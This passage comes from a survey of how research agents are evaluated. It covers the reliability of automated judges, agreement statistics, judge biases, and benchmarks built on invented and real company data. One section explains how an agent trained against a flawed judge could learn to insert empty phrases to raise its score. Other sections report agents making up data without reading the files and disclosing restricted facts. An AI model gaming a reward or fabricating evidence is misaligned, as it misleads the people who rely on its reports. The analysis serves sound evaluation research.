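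Part of that improvement may come from chance agreement, since two markers who choose at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. The second judge may also have helped. Still, there are good reasons to expect narrow questions to work better. A judge can tell whether a report gives the month in which Sudria's ban began just by reading it, but to decide whether the report is thorough, the judge has to work out which topics matter and what separates a 3 from a 4.

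Judges also use only a small part of a wide scoring scale. *DeepResearch RewardBench*, a test of judges from November 2026, reports that models scoring whole reports out of 100 mostly gave 80 or 85, so reports of different quality often tied. Showing the judge two reports and asking which was better raised accuracy by an average of 24.8 percentage points.

Detailed criteria make marks more consistent too. Huang and colleagues, the EverydayBench team, had the judge mark 50 pieces of work five times each. Marks for the same work had a standard deviation of 4.5 points with one general prompt and 2.6 with a rubric for the task. Adding the results of the source checks cut this to 1.4, though a consistent judge can still be wrong if it repeats the same mistake.

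Some narrow questions remain hard for automated judges. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two models' verdicts on the criteria in ResearcherBench. The models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 items from three report benchmarks and 843 from coding tasks. For each item, the judge reads a report, or the record of a coding agent's work, and decides whether it meets one criterion. Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.808), and the team rechecked the text to settle the rest.

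People found that the reports failed 61% of the research criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as failed would be right 61% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. That judge would score 50% on this measure.

| Judge | Research: all | Coding: all | Research: facts | Research: logic | Research: numbers | Research: format |
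|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 91.0% | 86.4% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% | 86.3% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% | 52.2% | 53.4% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
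| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% | – | – | – | – |

The best automated judge did as well as people at marking research reports, even though the people had an advantage because their own labels went into the answer key. But the test was easier than real marking because the team had removed criteria that were ambiguous, called for a subjective preference or combined several conditions. Many benchmarks contain some criteria like these.

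The judges made two common kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini passed a report that gave this period as its scope but used older evidence. At other times they added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed a report that described the right software filter because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

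The errors of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude overlapped by only 16.1% on average in the research tasks. A panel of judges from different companies might therefore outvote many individual mistakes, but Peng and colleagues tested voting only among repeated answers from the same model.

### Wording, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues used a fifth of the items to test how the marking procedure affects six of the judges. For research reports, telling a judge to accept equivalent wording changed its balanced accuracy by −2.5 to +2.4 points, depending on the judge. Telling it to require explicit and complete coverage changed its balanced accuracy by −4.0 to +1.0 points. For coding, the second instruction changed balanced accuracy by −9.2 to +11.8 points, so a prompt that helps one judge can harm another.

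Marking several criteria in one call saves money. DRBench Pro (Huang et al.) would need 705,632 calls to mark 16 agents on 44,102 criteria one at a time, each including a whole report. With four criteria per call, balanced accuracy on research reports changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points. With three, one judge lost 6.5 points, so some of these differences are probably noise. In coding, every judge was less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points.

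Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the judge is usually right about that criterion. If it is right with probability p on each attempt, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Three votes therefore raise an accuracy of 80% to 90%, but lower an accuracy of 40% to 35%. With research reports, voting raised balanced accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Most judges gained more from voting in coding, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes because it was consistently wrong about many criteria.

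### Judging whole reports

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares automated judges' verdicts on whole documents with those of human experts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, each marked by three experts. It also includes 640 new documents in Chinese and English, which people marked for structure, presentation and bias. Other parts cover scientific surveys, clinical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning.

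The team tested seven models, one of them with its reasoning mode on and off. Each judge worked with no guidance, with a rubric, with reference material or with both. In most parts of the benchmark, accuracy is the share of pairs of documents that the judge put in the same order as the experts. The average across all 32 combinations was 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Rubrics helped considerably on research reports:

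| Documents | No guidance | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| 640 new documents | 41.8% | 47.9% |

A judge can order fewer than half of the pairs correctly without doing worse than a coin toss, because a pair counts as wrong if the judge gives both documents the same mark and the experts don't. Without guidance, Qwen3-Max ordered only 42.8% of the pairs of new documents correctly, yet its marks had a rank correlation of 0.35 with people's.

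Some of the errors are cases where a judge gave no verdict. Certain models couldn't fit the report, reference and rubric into their input, and some refused to mark documents involving criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted these failures as wrong answers. That is reasonable when testing judges, but a benchmark that gave the report a zero in these cases would penalise the agent for the judge's failure.

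Automated judges could also give a high score to a report that was wide-ranging but not very useful. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens, but only a few sentences were on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

### What judges mark when they have no rubric

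DeepResearch RewardBench tests how well judges compare reports without seeing the rubric. It has 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question, chosen for fairly similar scores and, where possible, similar lengths. GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 91.9% of the pairs, but no judge put more than 60.6% of the sets of four in the right order.

The researchers then analysed 52 wrong judgments by three models:

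| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marking something the rubric doesn't ask for (rubric misalignment) | 63.5% | Preferring newer sources and test results when the rubric gives more weight to explaining why a rival method works |
| Gaps in the judge's knowledge | 7.7% | Calling a real box-office record fabricated |
| Overlooking missing or invented sources | 7.7% | Rewarding precise figures in a report with no references |
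| Mistaking length or structure for quality | 7.7% | Choosing diagrams and clear headings over a report that cites the official specification |
| Other | 13.5% | Giving no reasoning |

These errors come from 20 difficult cases, but an automated classification of all the wrong judgments put the largest class at almost the same share, 61.5%. The judges hadn't seen the rubric, and a sensible reader might also prefer newer sources, so the errors don't prove that the judges reasoned badly. The answers counted as correct came from other LLM judges that did use the rubrics, and were then checked by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. These people agreed with one another only 63% of the time at first, and about 85% after discussion.

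The result shows that a capable model that chooses its own criteria will often grade something other than what the benchmark's makers intended. Using more judges won't fix this, because all three models made this error at about the same rate. A panel is more likely to correct errors that came mostly from one model, such as gaps in knowledge (Qwen3-235B) or a bias toward structure (DeepSeek-V3).

### Why published agreement figures aren't comparable

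Most benchmark makers check their judge against people, but they do so in very different ways:

| Check | What people did | Sample | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverydayBench, sources | Sorted claims into supported, partly supported and unsupported | 90 claims | Weighted kappa 0.709 | Weighted kappa 0.810 |
| EverydayBench, rubric marks | Gave marks from 1 to 5 | 72 parts of results | Weighted kappa 0.628 | Weighted kappa 0.642 |
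| *DRBench* | Decided whether a finding was in the ground truth | 264 findings | 91.3%, kappa 0.683 | – |
| DRBench Pro | Labelled criteria | – | Macro-F1 0.893 | – |
| *A Tale of Two Graphs* | Accepted or rejected the judge's marks and reasons | 254 criteria | 97.5% accepted | AC1 0.95 |

The 97.5% is the least informative of these figures. The five people in that study saw the judge's mark and its reasoning, then decided whether both were reasonable. Someone who would have given a 5 can still find a 7 reasonable after reading the argument for it. The EverydayBench markers gave their own marks, which is a much stricter test. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't equivalent to the ordinary kappa in the DRBench row.

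The mix of passes and failures matters as well. In these two invented samples, a judge and a person agree on 90 of 100 claims:

| | Evenly mixed claims | Mostly sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the person passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
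| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the second sample, the judge catches only five of the ten claims that the person failed. Raw agreement doesn't show this, but kappa and macro-F1 fall. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does, rises because its estimate of chance agreement is much lower when one verdict dominates. *LiveEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated web pages, uses AC1 for this kind of lopsided data. Neither measure is wrong, but readers can't compare a kappa with an AC1, so it would help if researchers published the four counts at the top of the table.

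DRBench's figures are consistent with a sample in which most findings received the same verdict. Agreement of 91.3% and a kappa of 0.683 imply chance agreement of about 73%, which would happen if each marker gave the more common verdict to roughly 84% of the findings. The two models in Autorubric agreed on 78.5% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.53, which implies chance agreement of only 54%.

Small samples add further uncertainty. On rubric marks, EverydayBench's judge appears to agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other (0.628 against 0.642). But when Huang and colleagues repeated the check for another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreement between the two people was only 0.570, lower than either person's agreement with the judge.

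Researchers can test a judge without relying on human opinions by planting known errors. Huang and colleagues altered 472 claims or citations, for example by changing a price, and their judge caught 90.7% of the errors. It also wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items (11.7%). At those rates, if 10 of a report's 100 claims were unsupported, the judge would flag about nine of them along with ten or eleven sound ones. The report's measured citation accuracy would be about 80% instead of 90%, and more than half of the flags would be wrong.

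### Bias for length, order and a judge's own family

The evidence for a general bias towards long reports is mixed. The chemistry report shows that length can mislead a judge, but padding reports in the RubricAtlas experiments didn't detectably raise their scores. Formatting can also mislead a judge, as the diagrams and headings did. Web addresses don't seem to, since removing them hardly changed the accuracy of the language models in DeepResearch RewardBench.

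Order bias is easier to demonstrate. Chen and colleagues showed judges the same two documents in both orders and counted how often each judge chose the same position both times. For clinical reviews, the rate ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning to 55.6% for GPT-5.2. Running both orders, as DeepEval does, removes much of this bias but doubles the number of judgments.

Several rankings offer evidence on whether judges favour models from their own company. EverydayBench uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, yet two Claude models tied for first place. DRBench Pro used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, but Claude wrote the criteria. Claude Opus 5's lead shrank when Kimi K2.6 rebuilt some of the tasks, which suggests that a model might benefit when one from the same family writes the criteria, even if another company's model does the marking.

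A ranking can't show whether a judge favours its own company's agents, though, because GPT-5.4 could give OpenAI's agents a few extra points and still put Claude first. To measure the bias, researchers would have judges from several companies and human experts mark the same reports. If Google's judge gave Google's agent five points more than the experts did, but matched the experts' marks for every other agent, that would be good evidence of favouritism.

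Changing the judge usually affects agents' scores more than their ranking. *DREAM* (2026) reports largely the same ranking of three agents with three judges, although one agent's score on one measure was 9.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.7 with DeepSeek V3.2. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) also reports similar rankings with alternative judges. Rankings are less reliable when agents score close together. In Autorubric, the gap between Google's and OpenAI's agents was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

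### Training an agent on the rubric that marks it

Developers also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, where a judge's marks for an agent's reports become the reward. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that separate checklist items work better for this than a single overall reward, because they show what was good or bad about an answer.

Training an agent with an automated judge also rewards whatever the judge passes by mistake. Suppose a judge passes the criterion "mentions a limitation of the study" whenever a report says that more research is needed. This might affect only a few scores among ordinary reports, but an agent trained with that judge could learn to put the sentence in every report. Its score would go up even though readers would learn nothing about the study from that sentence. If a benchmark then used the same judge and similar criteria, the agent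 would seem to have improved.

Random errors matter less here, because they don't consistently reward any particular behaviour. Repeated votes can average them out, but they don't remove the consistent errors, which an agent can learn to exploit. Peng and colleagues warn that judges' mistakes can affect training in this way. RuVerBench doesn't measure the size of the effect, because its reports came from agents that hadn't trained against the judges it tests. A judge with 95% balanced accuracy on those reports could do much worse on reports from an agent that had learned its weaknesses.

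The best check is to have the original judge, a different judge using new criteria, and people each score the agent before and after training. If the agent's score rises by ten points with the original judge but only two with people, most of the gain is probably not real.

### When the agent knows more than the judge

One question in DeepResearch RewardBench was about the highest-earning Chinese films. Both reports gave the record as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, so this is about 15.4 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B, the judge, misread it as 154.46 billion yuan and called the figure fabricated. It also had no information about the success of the film, *Nezha 2*, which came out in January 2025. DeepResearch RewardBench concludes that a judge must be at least as capable as the model that wrote the report.

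That seems too strict for narrow criteria, because the criterion can supply knowledge the judge lacks. If the criterion gives the correct box-office total, the judge only has to find that number in the report. This is why Gemini 2.5 Pro can plausibly grade much newer agents in DRBench Pro, and why Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reached 88.1% on research reports in RuVerBench. The judge still has to read the report properly, and Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing.

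A weaker judge is more of a problem when it has to assess an argument or discovery missing from its checklist. Reference material helps when there is one correct answer. In the part of LongJudgeBench where judges decide whether a final answer is right, it raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. But if the reference is wrong and the agent finds the mistake, the judge may mark down the agent's correct answer. A person, or a judge that can open the original sources, would need to check answers that disagree with the reference. Checking only those answers would miss cases where the agent and the reference made the same mistake.

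### When experts disagree

An automated judge can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree with each other. When Du and colleagues tested RACE, it agreed with the experts on 71.3% of the pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. This might suggest that RACE agrees with experts about as often as any judge could, or even that it judges better than an expert.

Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it 80% of the time. Two experts would then agree on about 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect judge would agree with any one expert 80% of the time and with the majority of three experts about 90% of the time. A judge with 71.3% agreement could therefore still improve considerably.

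Removing the hard cases makes an automated judge look better. For some of their other measures, Du and colleagues left out tasks on which the experts' marks showed no consistency. This makes the results easier to interpret, but limits them to questions on which experts broadly agree, which may not be the ones people most need a research agent to answer.

The model also assumes that one report really is better. If one expert wants breadth and another wants depth, a judge that matches their average may suit neither. Benchmark designers can define the reader in the task or publish separate scores for each kind of reader.

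## What changes when the evidence includes private company data?

Researchers who test agents on private company data usually have to invent the company. They know which facts the files contain because they put them there, and the files stay the same between runs. But invented files tend to be cleaner than real ones, and an agent that does well on them may still miss things an employee would know.

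Companies can't publish their customers' emails as a test set, and the obvious substitutes are poor. For example, *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), from the company Eon, points out that software vendors' demo accounts contain little data and no history.

| | Public web | Invented company | Real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the makers know the right answer | They research it or start from a known source | They plant it | They ask staff or search the records |
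| Whether the evidence changes between runs | Yes | The company files don't, but the web does | Yes |
| Where the evidence is | Mostly web pages | Simulated mail, chat, slides, spreadsheets and databases | The same kinds of source, with years of history |
| Who may see it | Almost anyone | Whoever the makers choose | Each employee sees a different part |
| Whether outsiders can repeat the test | In part | Yes, apart from the web searches | No |

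### How DRBench plants its facts

*DRBench* has 100 tasks set in three invented companies: a supermarket chain called Lee's Market, an online healthcare provider and a maker of electric cars. Each task requires a report that combines information from the company's files and the public web. In one, a manager at Lee's Market wants to know how the chain can use FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing food, to improve food safety and customers' trust.

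ServiceNow's researchers built the tasks in five stages. Language models wrote the drafts and three people checked them:

1. A model writes profiles of the company and of the employee who wants the report.
2. The team looks for dated pages on the subject in journals and industry reports, and people choose one. A model extracts facts from it. One fact for the FSMA 204 task is that US grocers were working towards a deadline of January 2026.
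3. A model drafts several questions that the page answers only in part. People choose one and edit it.
4. A model invents company facts that help to answer the question, such as that 85% of the chain's suppliers of high-risk food comply with the rule. It also invents distractors, which are plausible facts that don't help.
5. A model writes a file around each fact, such as an email, a chat, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. It outlines the file, inserts the fact and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant text.

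The ground truth has 1,093 facts, or about 11 per task. Some are planted in the company's files and others come from the public page. In a sample of 15 tasks, distractors outnumber the helpful company facts by about two to one.

The files are in a working file-sharing service, chat program, mailbox and file browser. The whole company runs in a software container, so every agent starts with identical files, but the web search is live. Although the team chose dated pages because their contents should stay the same, those contents can still become outdated. For example, the January 2026 deadline has passed, so an up-to-date report has no reason to say that grocers are working towards it, and could lose a mark for leaving that out.

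### How DRBench scores a report

An LLM judge produces four scores, each out of 100:

- Insight recall is the share of the ground-truth facts that appear in the report.
- Distractor avoidance is 100 minus the percentage of distractors that appear in the report.
- Factuality is the share of the report's findings that their cited sources support. A finding with no citation counts as unsupported. For the rest, a program finds the five most relevant passages in the cited document and the judge reads those.
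- Report quality is an average of six marks for qualities such as depth, coherence and relevance to the employee's role.

For recall, the judge reads only the first *k* findings, where *k* is the number of ground-truth facts plus five. Without this cut-off, an agent could score 100% by copying every file into its report. On a task with seven facts, the judge reads 12 findings, so a correct fact in thirteenth place doesn't count. The extra five leave some room for useful findings that aren't on the list, but a thorough report that starts with background could lose marks because the listed facts come too late.

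DRBench combines the four scores with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest of them. ServiceNow's own agent, running on GPT-5, scored 36.52 for recall, 72.11 for factuality, 93.22 for distractor avoidance and 93.41 for quality:

4 / (1/36.52 + 1/72.11 + 1/93.22 + 1/93.41) = 63.81

The ordinary average would be 73.8. Perfect scores for distractor avoidance and quality would raise the harmonic mean only to 65.3, while increasing recall to 50 would raise it to 72.3. An agent therefore gains little by improving other aspects of a report that lacks the important facts.

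### Polished reports with missing facts

The published results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. "In apps" means that the agent had to find the files in the office software, and "supplied" means that it received them directly:

| Agent | Files | Recall | Factuality | Distractor avoidance | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
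| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | Supplied | 41.96 | 83.64 | 96.88 | 93.02 | 70.35 |
| Gemini | Supplied | 40.88 | 81.32 | 96.41 | 91.54 | 68.90 |
| ServiceNow's agent, GPT-5 | Supplied | 38.91 | 75.84 | 95.46 | 92.18 | 66.43 |
| ServiceNow's agent, GPT-5 | In apps | 36.52 | 72.11 | 93.22 | 93.41 | 63.81 |
| Perplexity | Supplied | 34.21 | 76.08 | 96.12 | 87.41 | 62.29 |
| ServiceNow's agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Supplied | 31.02 | 72.31 | 95.64 | 86.94 | 58.80 |
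| ServiceNow's agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 | In apps | 22.6 | 68.4 | 94.9 | 84.1 | 49.20 |
| ServiceNow's agent, Llama-3.1-405B | In apps | 16.1 | 69.3 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 40.68 |

Every agent wrote well-organised reports that lacked most of the expected facts. Llama's reports scored 88.6 for quality with a recall of only 16.1.

When ServiceNow's agent had to find the files in the apps, its recall fell by 2.4 points with GPT-5 and 8.4 points with DeepSeek. Making a detailed plan first reduced the drop with DeepSeek to 3.7 points. But getting to the files was not the main difficulty, since even the best product found only 42% of the facts when given all the files.

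A low distractor rate is weak evidence that an agent chooses facts well, because a report that contains few planted facts will also contain few distractors. A better test compares that rate with the share of right facts included. With GPT-5, the agent's reports included 36.5% of the right facts and 6.8% of the distractors, so the agent was clearly choosing well. With GPT-4o and no special planning, the figures were 13.2% and 4.2%, a much weaker preference for the right facts.

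A separate agent, running on GPT-4.1, could use the office software only by clicking and typing in a browser. It found 1.11% of the facts. It often opened irrelevant files or kept repeating an ineffective click until it used up its 50 steps.

No agent found the public facts the tasks required. On the FSMA 204 task, agents searched for broad phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of the rule itself. ServiceNow's researchers conclude that the agents didn't notice what was missing from the company's files.

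The scoring may be partly to blame, because the public facts come from one page that the agent cannot identify. Another task is about how personalised offers could raise sales at Lee's Market. The ground truth includes a consulting firm's estimate that retailers who are good at personalisation grow about 10 percentage points faster than their peers. With GPT-5, the agent instead cited outside sources for a revenue gain of 5% to 15% and got no credit, though a manager might have found either figure useful.

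This also limits the recall an agent can reach. Three of the seven facts in that task are public, so an agent that found every company fact and none of the public ones would score 57%. The agent with GPT-5 scored 43%. Separate recall scores for company facts and public facts would make the results easier to interpret.

### Missing answers, databases and planted mistakes

It is hard to prove that an answer doesn't exist on the open web, but people who invent a company's data can leave an answer out and know that it is missing. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented company to test whether a system recognises that information is missing. Its benchmark, HERB, has 815 questions with answers and 699 without. One unanswerable question is about links to demonstrations of competitors' products, which nobody in the company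 has discussed.

HERB simulates a software company with 30 products and 530 employees, some of whom share a name. Its 39,190 items are mostly chat messages, along with documents, meeting transcripts and proposed code changes. To find everyone who reviewed a product plan, a system has to look beyond the document, because some people gave their comments in a chat or a meeting.

In the 2025 tests, the best agent averaged 32.96 out of 100. When the researchers skipped the search and gave models all the files about the relevant product, the best model scored 76.55. They conclude that finding the evidence was the main problem, as it was for the models tested on BrowseComp-Plus.

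Much company information is in databases, which an agent has to query in a formal language such as SQL. Snowflake's *HybridDeepResearch* (2026) combines databases with web search. A typical question is "Which of the company's main suppliers has the port strike affected?" The agent needs to find the main suppliers in the database and the affected firms in the news, then return only the names on both lists. A common mistake is to return every firm in the news story.

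Snowflake drops any task that an agent can solve from memory, from the database alone or from text alone, so that the remaining tasks need both sources. This extends the closed-book control to each source, and other benchmarks of private data could usefully do the same. For example, agents' low recall of public facts on DRBench would be easier to interpret if agents had also attempted the tasks without web access.

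Tasks that start on the web and end in the database are the hardest, because the agent has to turn a finding from the news into a precise query. Snowflake tested three agent systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its own came first. Snowflake sells a research product built on that system, and it provides the full methodology only on request. Its tasks use public web pages in place of internal documents, so they are a better test of moving between databases and text than of reading company files.

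Files can contain mistakes as well as gaps. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, put realistic errors into the files for 70 management consulting tasks, each with two to four files. Two tables might use different units, or a footnote might contradict the main text. Other traps involve calculations, such as using a simple average where the agent should use a weighted one.

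Former consultants marked each result from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and the benchmark also has about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task. A result is acceptable if it averages at least 2.5, has no zeros and passes at least 80% of the checks. The last three rows of this table come from a language model's classification of the consultants' comments:

| Of 70 tasks | OpenAI o3 Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research |
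|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable results | 11 (15.7%) | 9 (12.9%) | 9 (12.9%) |
| Made-up data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Missed a trap | 10 | 24 | 13 |
| Didn't read the files | 3 | 27 | 4 |

No agent produced an acceptable result on 45 of the tasks. The agents' acceptance rates are too close to rank them, but they failed in very different ways. Claude, which ran as a general model with web search, often didn't read the files at all and made up the missing content. In a report on delivery riders in India, it cited a data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions from Stack Overflow.

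An agent that hasn't opened a file can't notice a trap inside it, so Claude's 24 missed traps don't show how carefully it reads. A fairer comparison would count only the tasks where the agent opened the relevant file.

### Tests on real company data

In *Don't Stop Early*, Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Salesforce's own sales records. Each agent wrote briefings on ten randomly chosen customers for salespeople about to meet them. The briefings covered topics such as the customer's goals, who makes its decisions and which competitors it might prefer.

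The team wrote a checklist of questions instead of planting facts. They started with 173 candidates, about half from experts and customer data and half from a language model's analysis of existing AI reports. Three salespeople unanimously judged 104 of them relevant, and their own suggestions brought the total to 124. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, and 4 or more means it is specific enough to be useful in a meeting.

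Access to internal data raised the share of useful answers by 8 to 10 percentage points. All three of these systems used GPT-4.1:

| System | Web only | Web and internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's system | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| DeerFlow | 49.8% | 57.6% |
| Open Deep Research | 46.4% | 54.8% |

That is a modest gain, considering how much a company knows about its customers. The checklist may be part of the reason the gain is small. Some of its questions came from reports by OpenAI's, Google's and DeerFlow's agents, so they may favour information those agents could find on the web.

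Another measure, internal information richness, is meant to show how well a report uses the company's private knowledge, but Google's agent scored 0.58 out of 1 without access to that knowledge. Salesforce's system scored 0.55 without it and 0.89 with it. Half the marks are for signs of inside knowledge, such as naming supporters within the customer's organisation or using internal terms. Only a fifth explicitly depend on agreement with the company's records. An agent could earn the rest from public information or by inventing something plausible. Planting facts in an invented company avoids this problem, because agents can't find those facts on the web.

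Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the records. The researchers partly make up for this by also running their system on the public DeepResearch Bench. On the sales briefings, the system did better with GPT-4.1 than with the newer GPT-5.1 (82.1% useful answers against 72.6%), but on the public benchmark it did better with GPT-5.1 (53.4 against 47.0). Someone choosing a model for the briefings by its public score would therefore have picked the worse one. The researchers attribute the difference to the briefings' fixed template, which leaves the model less to plan.

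*DeepResearch Retail* (Ferreira, Di Palo and colleagues, 2026) also uses real data, from online shopping. Its agents combine a retailer's internal tools with web search, and the evaluation scores their answers for quality and faithfulness to the evidence. Performance improved when agents could use information from web pages and when several specialised agents divided the work.

### Access rights

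At a real company, two employees who ask the same question may be entitled to different answers. A store manager at Lee's Market might be allowed to see sales figures but not salaries or plans to close a branch. An agent working for that manager should stay within the same limits.

These benchmarks mostly don't test whether agents respect permissions or confidentiality. DRBench protects its applications with passwords but gives the agent a working login. The Salesforce researchers say they didn't enforce permissions because all the work took place in a controlled internal setting. Eon's simulated company gives agents read-only access, which stops them from changing records but not from reading too much. CRMArena-Pro, a sales benchmark, does test confidentiality.

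Ordinary recall can reward a report for disclosing private facts to someone who isn't allowed to see them. Suppose a task has ten planted facts and the store manager is allowed to see only six. A report with all ten would score 100%, even though it discloses four facts it should have left out, while a report with only the six permitted facts would score 60%.

This is easy to fix with an invented company, because its makers can decide who may see each file. They could run the same question for two employees with different access rights, measure recall on the facts each may see, and separately count any restricted facts the agent reveals. That count should cover summaries as well as quotations, since "costs will fall after the spring closures" reveals the plan without quoting any file. Agents can also reveal private facts to outsiders through their web searches, a risk that *MosaicLeaks* (2026)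 examines.

### Are invented companies too tidy?

DRBench's planted facts are easy to recognise once the agent opens the right file, because each is a complete statement, often with a figure and a date. People also spot-checked the files for contradictions, which are common in real company files. A contract, an old draft and a salesperson's notes may give different prices for the same deal, and an employee would know which one applies.

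*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) creates this kind of messy data by simulating a company's history. In one example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on the third day. The change leaves behind an old sales table, a new table with blanks for the first two days, and a memo about the new menu. These records are consistent because they come from the same event. Deleting values from a clean table would leave gaps with no memo to explain them.

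The Google team generated seven sets of company data with 256 questions. The largest set has about 1,000 working tables. For 64% of the questions, the documents or glossary also contain an outdated version of a fact the agent needs. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% of the questions correctly when given only the database structure, 71.2% with one retrieved document, and 86.6% to 88.8% when it could search for itself. Counting answers that differed only in format as correct would raise the top score to about 94%.

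A strong model from late 2026 coped with this mess, but the documents are unusually helpful because they include details that few office memos have. Of the facts that an agent needs, 91% name the exact table, column or code, and 93% of the documents include fragments of SQL.

Claude did worse when it had to consider a record's history. One question was about how many customers were in a loyalty scheme's Bronze tier on 21 August. An update on 26 August had overwritten the main table, and the right answer, 826, was in a table of past records. Claude used the main table and answered 880 in all 12 runs.

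The generator also introduces errors of its own. In the six smaller datasets, 6.2% of the required relationships between values were wrong, for example because a program had filled two related columns independently. The answer key is still correct because the team computes it from the finished database, but these errors aren't necessarily like the ones real employees make.

In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) try to measure how realistic an invented company is. Their generator creates a single record of everything true about the company, then shows parts of it through simulations of 66 business products, so the same customer appears in the sales system, the help desk and the recorded calls. The generator also plants flaws such as duplicates and empty fields in 3% of records.

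The team compared 23 generated companies with statistics about real businesses, such as the share of support requests that are urgent. Average realism rose from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100 after they improved the generator. A second program, which looks for signs of artificial data such as evenly spaced timestamps, flagged 55.2% of records before the changes and none afterwards.

These scores show that the generator meets its own targets. It draws its data from the same statistics that the scorecard checks, and three of the 13 targets are estimates without a source. The checks are still useful for catching obvious faults, such as an early company whose 74,167 lines of recorded conversation were made from just 42 sentences. But a score of 99.1 doesn't mean an employee would mistake the data for a real company's, and the team had no real company's data to compare it with.

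### Facts that nobody wrote down

Questions about invented company data can be unrealistic even when the data's statistics are realistic. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question about an invented financial technology company with 250 customers. For the first kind, the question or a company document states every rule the agent needs. For the second, the answer depends on a fact that no document states, and the obvious record is misleading.

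One question of the second kind is about the discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract sets the discount at 0%, but at the end of a recorded call a salesperson promises five percentage points for each month in which the customer reported an urgent problem, up to 15. The help desk's records show urgent reports in four different months, which would make 20 points, so the customer is owed 15%. The agent also has to work out that the discount starts in December 2023 and covers ten months.

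The researchers tested six models in two harnesses, one of which let the model write and run code. There were 27 questions with stated rules and eight with hidden facts, and each agent tried the hidden-fact questions three times:

| Model | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, better harness (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
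| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence for the objection that tidy tests overstate agents' abilities. Claude Sonnet 5 matched Claude Fable 5.1 when the rules were written down, but got only a third as many questions right when they weren't. A benchmark that only asked about written rules would have made the two look equally suitable for company research. The sample is small, though, with eight questions about one company. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5.1's success rate on hidden facts runs from 55% to 88%.

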